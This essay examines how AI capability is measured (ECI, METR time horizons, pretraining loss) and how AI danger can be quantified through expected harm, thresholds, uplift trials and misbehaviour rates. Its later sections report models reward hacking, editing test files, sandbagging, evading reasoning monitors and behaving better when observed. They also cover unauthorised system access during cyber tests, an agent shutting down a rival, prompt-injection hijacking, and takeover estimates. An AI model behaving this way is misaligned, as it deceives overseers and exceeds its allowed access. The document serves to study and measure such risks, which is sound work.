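Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* makes ECI values more concrete by turning them back into benchmark scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 130, solved 7 percent of a mock version of the AIME and 1 percent of the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, solved 87 percent and 25 percent. The 20-point difference in ECI corresponded to a difference of 80 percentage points on the mock AIME and 24 on FrontierMath.

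### The curve sets the intervals

On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, the steps from 50 to 73 percent, from 73 to 88 and from 88 to 95 are all one unit. They are equal because of the curve's shape, and other curves give other intervals. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, on which the first step is about three times as large as the last. The line and the logistic curve fit the data almost equally well, with the line explaining 86.8 percent of the variation and the curve 86.4 percent.

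Lewis concedes that a choice like this one changes only details. He could even replace the index with the models' ranks and get a similar graph, since the two correlate at about 0.97. This doesn't reassure him, because rank is a bad measure of progress. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, its final model would rank many more places above the old one, even though it would be the same model.

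A bigger change leaves the fit untouched. Define a model's strength as S = e^C and a benchmark's as T = e^D. The formula then becomes

score = S^α / (S^α + T^α)

and every predicted score is identical to what it was before. The models that were 3 units apart now differ in strength by a factor of e³, or about 20. If C rises by the same amount every year, S grows exponentially. No benchmark result could ever favour one description over the other, because both predict the same results.

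With α equal to 1, S has a natural meaning, because S/T is the odds of a right answer. Chess ratings work similarly, since a difference in rating corresponds to odds of winning. Lewis accepts that this is a real ratio scale for games, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. But a model that beats another in 999 programming contests out of 1,000 is not 999 times as good a programmer, and might be only slightly better but very consistent. The index doesn't have this meaning anyway, because its slopes vary between benchmarks. An extra unit of C multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2.

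The intervals matter when someone claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and 0.69 a year after that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar change in several measures and connects it with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

Lewis offers another explanation, that models may have improved steadily while the tests shifted towards what the new models did best. New benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also multiplied in 2024, and he calculates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The fit can distinguish faster improvement from steeper tests only by assuming that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, because without that assumption the data give only an order.

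He admits that his evidence fits a real acceleration equally well. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests, because models could have improved faster at the things the new benchmarks test. METR's finding about Anthropic partly uses the same index, so its factor of two depends on the same assumption about the curve.

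### Minutes or doublings

METR's own best-known measure has a unit that everybody understands. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the model's success rates and find where it crosses 50 percent. In symbols,

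P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

where t is how long the task takes a person and h is the horizon. This is the formula for the index again, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The advantage is that difficulty comes from a clock instead of from the models' own results. With α equal to 1 and logarithms to base 2, a model with a horizon of one hour would complete 73 percent of half-hour tasks and 27 percent of two-hour tasks. The hour is the person's, and the model may take far less.

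Minutes form a ratio scale, and Lewis shows the consequence of also treating them as amounts of capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 would be about 2.5 times as capable.

| Scale | Everything up to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, starting from zero | 293 | 426 |
| Doublings, starting from one minute | 8.2 | 1.3 |

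Measured in minutes, one version update was a larger advance than the entire history of computing before it, but measured in doublings, it was less than a sixth of the distance from one minute to the earlier model. The second row needs an arbitrary starting point because no number of halvings reaches zero. Starting from one second instead of one minute would change its first figure from 8.2 to 14.1, but the step between the two models would still be 1.3.

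The same oddity arises with anything that doubles at regular intervals, because the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it. The figures for these two models are also very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), and its lower end is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5.

Lewis would rather count doublings because, he suggests, the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. A fluent reader of German might need two minutes for a page that takes a beginner with a dictionary two hours, yet few of us would say the fluent reader is sixty times as good at German. If Lewis is right, the exponential curve reflects how human working time grows and need not reflect how AI improves. He also finds that a model's horizon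 roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of METR's tasks it solves, so a steady rise in the share of tasks solved becomes an exponential rise in minutes.

The two famous graphs of AI progress, a fairly straight line for the index and a steep upward curve for the horizon, are nearly the same graph. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the index. This formula accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It implies that when the best models gained 0.55 units in a year, their horizon grew by a factor of 7.6.

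A model's usefulness depends on which tasks people have. This weakens the argument that minutes are a unit of usefulness, if not of intelligence, because employers pay for labour by the hour and a model with twice the horizon can do twice as much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the horizon at 80 percent success on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted by extrapolations of METR's chart, which also gives horizons in hours but for different work.

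METR has openly listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score them, no other agents take part, resources are seldom limited and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. Witkin, a severe critic of the measure, quotes this list. In January 2026, METR also published a note in which Thomas Kwa, one of its researchers, corrected misreadings of the measure.

Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time of METR's time horizons less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by as much as 10 percent. This is expected, because multiplying every human time by the same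 number multiplies every horizon by that number and leaves the ratios between horizons unchanged. This reasoning would fail if METR had tended to give the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

The finding that horizons on tasks of this kind have been doubling at a certain pace is reasonably secure. Concluding from this that "capability is growing exponentially" requires assuming that capability is proportional to minutes, and the table is a good reason not to assume that.

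### When the tests run out

Every test has a highest possible score. When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*), and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

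A graph of that score has to flatten from here, however much the models improve. The logistic curve corrects for this by stretching the ends of the range, but it also stretches the errors there. With a slope of 1, a model that went from 97.6 to 98.8 percent would gain 0.7 units, while the same 1.2 points would be worth about 0.05 units near the middle. A couple of mistakes in the answer key could therefore look like a large advance. A perfect score would put the model infinitely far above the benchmark. For this reason, Epoch AI says that scores near 0 or 100 percent are poor indicators of which model is more capable.

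When models reach the top of a benchmark, the index adds a harder one, and METR can similarly add longer tasks. This is difficult because timing a week-long task properly takes a person a week, and several people should do it, since their speeds differ. Most of the tasks that determined METR's original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* puts very few of them above 16 hours.

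While METR was short of long tasks, that second work estimated new models' horizons from their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index, using the straight-line relation between the index and the logarithm of the horizon. This is a sensible stopgap, but a horizon calculated from the index can't be used as independent evidence for the index.

METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The paper reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

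Some of the new tasks are so long that METR estimated the human time instead of measuring it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For those tasks, the measure relies on METR's judgement rather than the timing that made it attractive. Other new tasks require judgement from the model. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results would be hard to put on the same axis as the coding tasks, because the time a person takes on a task is a poor guide to how good the result has to be.

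### An exact number

Pretraining loss, the prediction error that researchers use to estimate effective compute, avoids most of these problems. It describes a model before the developer trains it to follow instructions or to reason. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in an unseen text, so zero would mean perfect prediction. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key, which could contain errors, and current models have not reached the best possible score.

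In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed this number, also called log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress and disclosed its values for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are, these losses correspond to average probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for the right token.

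Nobody could have predicted from those percentages that the last model would solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet in the first two and a half of those years, OpenAI's models rose from 1 percent to 87 percent on the mock AIME, largely because they had learned to reason at length.

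Even the true zero is of limited use, because code is never entirely predictable and some unknown amount of loss will always remain. If this floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of it. With a floor of 0.5, the same falls would remove about a fifth and a third. OpenAI expects smaller improvements to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as loss approaches the floor, which implies that equal steps in loss are not equal steps in capability.

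In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. This is a genuine comparison of rates, though Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. But the comparison doesn't show that capability is growing seven times as fast. Capability grew a great deal during the slow period while loss barely moved, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

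### Replies to Lewis

Several people replied to Lewis that the measures agree too closely to justify his pessimism. One cited the close relation between the index and the horizon as evidence that both measure the same thing, as different intelligence tests do. (The reply gave the correlation as 0.85, but that is the share of variation explained, and the correlation is about 0.92.) Lewis largely accepts this argument. Agreement supports ranking some models as more capable in general, but it doesn't establish how far apart they are. Two measures can be almost perfectly related even when one rises linearly and the other exponentially, as the index and the horizon do.

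Another objector pointed out that the logarithm of the horizon plots as a straight line, so the shape is no mystery. Lewis answers that anyone can plot either version. He is asking whether capability is proportional to the horizon, to its logarithm or to something else, and choosing an axis doesn't settle that.

A more practical response was that the exact shape of the curve often won't matter if every measure is improving fast. This seems right for many decisions. A ranking is enough for a company choosing a model, or for a rule that covers models matching the most advanced ones. Someone planning for the effects of a model that can do a month's work needs no general unit of capability, because the trend in horizons can help predict when horizons will reach a month. The shape does matter for judging whether progress is slowing down, or how much AI speeds up AI research.

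Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure. It has a unit, and people already know why they care about it. If customers will pay twice as much for a new model, that shows what the difference is worth to them, though it doesn't mean the model is twice as capable. But prices, revenues and wages also depend on competition, habits and how quickly firms reorganise, so they tend to reflect a capability late.

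He also considers giving up the idea altogether. On this deflationary view, there are only the measures and the transformations between them. We can say that a certain gain on the index goes with a doubling of the horizon, and some scales may suit some purposes better, but no scale is a truer measure of "AI capability" than another, because there is no further quantity to measure. This is close to operationalism, though it includes the relations between procedures as well as the procedures.

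Lewis doesn't fully accept this view, because he thinks it would turn some things we know about capability into mere conventions. Nobody can say exactly what makes a happy childhood, but defining it by the cost of the birthday presents would be wrong, as would defining musicianship as notes per minute. He adds that people can often compare differences without units. The United States differs more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, and we can know this without being able to give the ratio.

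A deflationist could say that those definitions are only useless, not false, but Lewis's case against minutes depends on more than usefulness. Lewis assumes that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 really was smaller than everything that came before, which is a comparison of two differences in capability. If there were only measures, the step would be larger in minutes and smaller in doublings, and neither result could be evidence against the scale used.

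## Is danger a quantity?

People who call an AI model dangerous can mean several things. Some mean that it can cause serious harm, for instance by finding flaws in the software that hospitals run on. Others mean that it is inclined to cause harm, for instance by deceiving its users or breaking rules when it gets the chance. A company's safety team may mean that harm is likely in a particular deployment, given who uses the model, what it can access and which safeguards surround it. An insurer would also consider how bad each possible harm would be, and would call the model dangerous if the expected harm is large.

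We can't say whether a mastiff is more dangerous than a terrier until we specify whether we mean how badly it could hurt someone, how inclined it is to bite, whether it can reach people, or how much harm it actually does. A mastiff whose jaws could break an arm may be gentle, or it may be bad-tempered but kept behind a high fence. In either case, a terrier that nips the postman every week probably does more harm.

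The properties don't always go together in AI models either. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to selected partners, because the model could find exploitable flaws in every major operating system and browser. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* relays the company's view that its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaves most nearly as its developer intends, can also be the one whose alignment failures are most dangerous. Mythos misbehaved less often than earlier models, but people would trust it with more important work and watch it less closely.

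### Expected harm

The sense that takes in most of the others is expected harm. For each possible outcome, multiply its probability by its severity, then add up the results:

H = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i in a given deployment over a given period, and sᵢ is how bad that outcome would be.

Suppose two models could each contribute to two harms in the coming year, a large cyberattack and a leak of private data. Model A has a 2 percent chance of contributing to an attack and a 10 percent chance of causing a leak. Model B's chances are 0.5 percent and 20 percent. If an attack would do £1,000 million of damage and a leak £50 million, A's expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 50, or £25 million, and B's is £15 million.

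| Case | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, a leak counts as 50 | 25 | 15 |
| A filter stops nine in ten of A's attacks | 7 | 15 |
| No safeguards, a leak counts as 200 | 40 | 45 |

Adding a filter to A reverses the ranking without changing A's abilities. A different view of how bad a leak is can also reverse it. If a leak counts as more than 150, B is the more dangerous model even without a filter, and someone who thinks the leaked files could expose informants to murder might count a leak as 200.

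Expected harm is therefore a property of a model in a particular deployment over a period of time. It also needs a baseline. If criminals can already get the same help from a free model, releasing another one adds little harm, even though people may do a lot of harm with it. A claim that the new model is dangerous can then be true if it refers to total harm but false if it refers to added harm. Anthropic's current safety policy calls for the company to be candid about both kinds of harm, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

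Nobody can measure expected harm directly, so companies and regulators use proxies. In a research post that Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wrote that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" (an eval is a test of a model's behaviour). Taken alone, that would be an operational definition of safety. But Anthropic also warned that the claim is only as sound as the eval. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, even though it would fail people who needed help.

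### Capability thresholds

The large AI companies publish frameworks for deciding which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and Critical if it could open new ones. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 did.

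Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that two of its newest models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released both models anyway, with what it describes as its strongest safeguards yet. Its thresholds indicate what a model could do, and OpenAI judges separately whether deploying the model is acceptable.

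The levels are ordinal, so two models at Critical may differ greatly, while a model just below the threshold may be nearly identical to one just above it. Companies can also move the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so an unchanged model could end up on the other side of one.

A model can cross a danger threshold without posing a large risk, even if the threshold stays fixed. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had wide access to Anthropic's unpublished data and examined the models that the company had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An early warning should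 come before the risk is high.

### Written tests and trials with novices

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, companies start with tests of dangerous knowledge. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3, released that spring, scored 44 percent.

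*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that came close to testing whether o3 could turn an amateur into a competent virologist. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone, and registered their analysis in advance. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

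Four of the 77 people with language models completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 without them. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, but even that difference could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

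So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It is therefore poor evidence that the models made no difference, but much better evidence that the written test had overstated the difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), a separate trial, supports this conclusion. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology problems done at a computer as those without. The models helped a great deal with answering questions and perhaps a little with laboratory work.

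Trials like these come closer to measuring danger than a written test does, but they are slow. The models in Hong's trial are now well over a year old, and far stronger ones have replaced them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that the company had since seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons, but he gave no numbers. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The trials also don't measure how many people want to build a weapon, whether they could get the materials, or how much a model could help someone who is already an expert.

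Security analysts face a similar problem with hackers. They have often judged how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication or by the range of techniques the attacker uses. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of real attacks that used AI with a standard catalogue of techniques and found patterns that challenge this assumption. If a model can supply the sophistication, a sophisticated attack is weaker evidence of who is behind it.

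Capability tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do, because its inclinations can also affect the results. A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this on a person's instructions, or to improve its chances of deployment. Anthropic treats sandbagging as a live possibility, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model may also appear to solve a hard task by exploiting a flaw in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

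### Rates of misbehaviour

There are separate tests for inclinations. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

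Even the lowest of these rates is not negligible. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for very close to zero, because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. At Astra's rate, a firm whose agents met a thousand such chances a day would see about eight dishonest actions. Most would presumably be trivial, but Gray Swan is concerned that a habit of cheating when the stakes are low may carry over to cases where they are high. That is plausible, but a cheating rate on low-stakes tasks cannot confirm it alone.

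There is good evidence that a procedure can be right or wrong about whether a model cheated in a given setting. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave models programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by editing the files that test their code. The researchers looked for cheating using hidden extra tests, a language model as judge and a check for edited files, then compared all three with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases.

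A single rate for a model is harder to defend. The non-profit Center for AI Safety has a rival test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated least on CheatBench, at 11 percent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent. Four OpenAI models had done better than Opus on Gray Swan's test, though the two tests may not have covered the same OpenAI models. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's makers, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* also found that the behaviour of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

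We would expect this if a propensity is a relation between behaviour and situation, as the dispositional account holds. The 0.8 percent is then an average over 25 situations that Gray Swan chose. It is informative about those situations and similar ones, and it measures only one inclination among many. A model that never cheats on its own account could still be easy for a criminal to take over. Gray Swan's tracker also covers this kind of hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in the material a model reads. Those attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

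Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results but a Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that it showed more signs of recognising tests than the previous model and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. So its cheating rate could be low partly because it behaves better when observed.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models behave in tests and in real use. The models often reasoned about what a test was looking for, yet they heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests had made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If this pattern holds generally, misbehaviour tests are fairly good at ranking models but poor at predicting how often each will misbehave, which we need to know to estimate expected harm.

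Some critics think misalignment has no coherent definition. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay sceptical of predictions of catastrophe, objects that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. This is a fair objection to combining everything called misalignment into one number, but not to testing for one specific behaviour, such as editing test files.

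### Counting incidents and users

Incidents have the advantage of being real, but a count of them depends on how hard someone looks. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no more cases of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

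A wider search improved the count, raising it from three to four without any change in what the models had done, so the count was an estimate that could be wrong. It is less clear what the count shows about the models, because all four cases arose in tests by one outside partner, who had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had in fact connected it. Had the partner set up the network properly, the count would have been zero and the models' inclinations would have been the same. Incident counts depend on opportunity as well as inclination, and they leave out harms that have not yet happened.

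Another stand-in for danger is the number of people who use a model. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk based on training compute, but it also mentions a model's reach. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a group led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy defined reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, and proposed that providers report it monthly. According to CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, they argued that a model far from the frontier can harm society if it is biased or misleading and millions of people rely on it. Providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report.

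For harms of that kind, total harm is roughly proportional to reach. If a model misleads one user in 10,000 about a medicine, it misleads 10,000 people when it has 100 million users. But reach doesn't measure what happens in each conversation, and it is a poor measure of harms that need only one user. Mythos had a tiny reach while Anthropic restricted it to partners, and a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories would have hardly any. Yet METR has looked for the most serious failures in this kind of internal use.

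### Why a risk is low

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sorted its findings by means, motive and opportunity, as Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* summarises them: what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether anything would stop them. The same division works as arithmetic. The probability that a model causes a given harm on purpose is

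p = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries)

Suppose models C and D both have a p of 0.25 percent. Model C has a 1 percent chance of being able to do the harm, a 50 percent chance of trying if it is able, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. Model D has a 50 percent chance of being able, a 1 percent chance of trying if it is able, and the same chance of getting past the safeguards. If the successors of both are certain to be able and nothing else changes, p rises to 25 percent for C's successor and to 0.5 percent for D's.

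So how a low probability is likely to change can depend heavily on which factor keeps it low. This matters in practice, as METR's view of Anthropic's models in October 2026 shows. In its August report, Anthropic had argued separately that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably contain much of the harm from other misalignment. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as Low, up from Very Low in February. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reported some of the behaviour behind the change, including an experiment in which several agents competed for resources and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

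Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

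METR and Anthropic gave the same overall rating for different reasons. If METR is right, the models resembled C more than D, and the factor that kept the risk low is the one changing fastest.

Nobody can yet measure the other factors reliably. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

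### Probabilities without frequencies

For common harms, an estimate of probability can start from the observed frequency. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in 3 of every 10,000 relevant conversations, that rate is a sensible estimate of the chance that it will do so in the next one. No AI system has ever taken over a country, so there is no frequency from which to start estimating the probability of a takeover.

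The absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If each new model independently had a 3 percent chance of causing one, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that 100 models caused none. The next model will also be more capable than the 100 before it, so their record may not apply to it.

People still give probabilities. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects a better response than that but still thinks the risk is very high. The Breakthrough writers distrust such figures as "seemingly precise" and would rather examine the particular routes to a disaster. That helps, but it still involves guesswork. If a disaster needs five steps, and we know only that each has between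 a 30 and a 70 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is anywhere from 0.2 to 17 percent.

On one view, Christiano's coin flip measures his degree of belief. The philosopher Frank Ramsey understood probability this way in a 1926 essay and tied it to betting, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s. Your probability of rain tomorrow is 30 percent if 30p is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains.

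The definition also explains why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Someone who would pay 60p for a ticket on rain and 60p for a ticket on no rain can be sold both for £1.20, and will collect only £1 whatever the weather. De Finetti thought there was no further fact for degrees of belief to match. He later wrote that "Probability does not exist", meaning that it exists only in people's opinions. His definition is as operational as any of Bridgman's.

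Ramsey saw that money is an imperfect instrument, because a pound matters less to the rich and some people enjoy gambling. He replaced it with a person's preferences among outcomes in general. Suppose you are indifferent between outcome a for certain and a gamble that gives b if an event happens and c if it does not. Your degree of belief in the event is then

p = (a − c) / (b − c)

where the letters stand for how much you value each outcome. If b is worth 10 to you, c is worth 0, and you would exchange the gamble for something worth 3, your degree of belief is 30 percent.

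Bets on a global catastrophe are a poor way to measure how likely people think it is. A ticket that pays out only if everyone is dead is worthless even to someone who is sure of the disaster. A bet can instead pay the pessimist £100 now and require her to repay £200 in ten years if humanity survives. But if a bank would lend her the same £100 for a repayment of £134, she should go to the bank however pessimistic she is, since in a catastrophe she would repay neither. She would be refusing the bet because the loan is cheaper, so her refusal would reveal nothing about her beliefs.

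Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued more generally against these definitions in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who holds some opinions more firmly than others but has no preferences. Bets can't define her degrees of belief because she is indifferent between all bets. Betting can also change the degree of belief it is supposed to measure. For example, accepting a bet that nobody will bet today changes the probability that nobody will. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief is a basic concept, which gets its content from its place in a theory of rational belief and decision. Bets are evidence of a person's degrees of belief, but that evidence is sometimes misleading.

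Their argument seems right, and it fits what happened to Bridgman's view of length. It implies that Christiano's degree of belief is a conceptual quantity, which even he could misreport. But that quantity describes Christiano, and people who ask how dangerous AI is want to know about AI.

An opinion can still be better or worse informed. When a good weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. We can check people who forecast AI in the same way on questions that resolve soon, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by June, and give more weight to those with good records. The check is indirect, because someone can be good at predicting test scores and bad at predicting takeovers. Many philosophers also hold that evidence supports a claim to a certain degree, regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, two people who say 50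 percent and 1 percent on the same evidence cannot both be correct. On de Finetti's view they can, provided that each person's probabilities are consistent with one another.

### Severity and values

The other half of the formula needs a number for how bad each outcome is, not just a ranking. Suppose one deployment has a 50 percent chance of a moderate harm, which counts as 1, and another has a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is 10 times as bad as the moderate harm, the first deployment has the higher expected harm, by 0.5 to 0.2. If it is 100 times as bad, the second does, by 2 to 0.5. The catastrophe ranks as worse in both cases, so the ranking can't determine which deployment has the higher expected harm.

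Ramsey's method can supply the missing numbers. Someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed moderate harm and a 10 percent chance of the catastrophe regards the catastrophe as 10 times as bad. If no harm counts as zero, this gives a ratio scale for that person, but another person's scale may differ without either being wrong about the facts.

Epidemiologists have faced this problem for decades. The Global Burden of Disease study of the 1990s gave less weight to years of life further in the future and most weight to years in early adulthood, so it counted the death of a newborn as a loss of about 33 years. The 2010 edition dropped both adjustments, used a slightly longer reference lifespan, and counted the same death as a loss of about 86 years, though the number of deaths was a matter of fact under both methods.

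With AI the choice of values can matter even more. A 1 percent chance of an event that kills 100 million people means 1,000,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills all 8 billion means 800,000, so the first risk looks worse. But anyone who also counts the people who would have lived in later centuries will judge the second far worse. Others reject multiplying deaths by probability. They think a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is worse than the certainty of one death, though the expected number is the same.

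Danger can be a quantity even though it depends on how severe people judge each outcome to be. Speed is also real, though it depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking down a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and perhaps 200 relative to the track. Similarly, once someone has stated the severities, the expected harm of a deployment depends on how likely the outcomes are, and an estimate of it can be too high or too low regardless of what anyone wants it to be.

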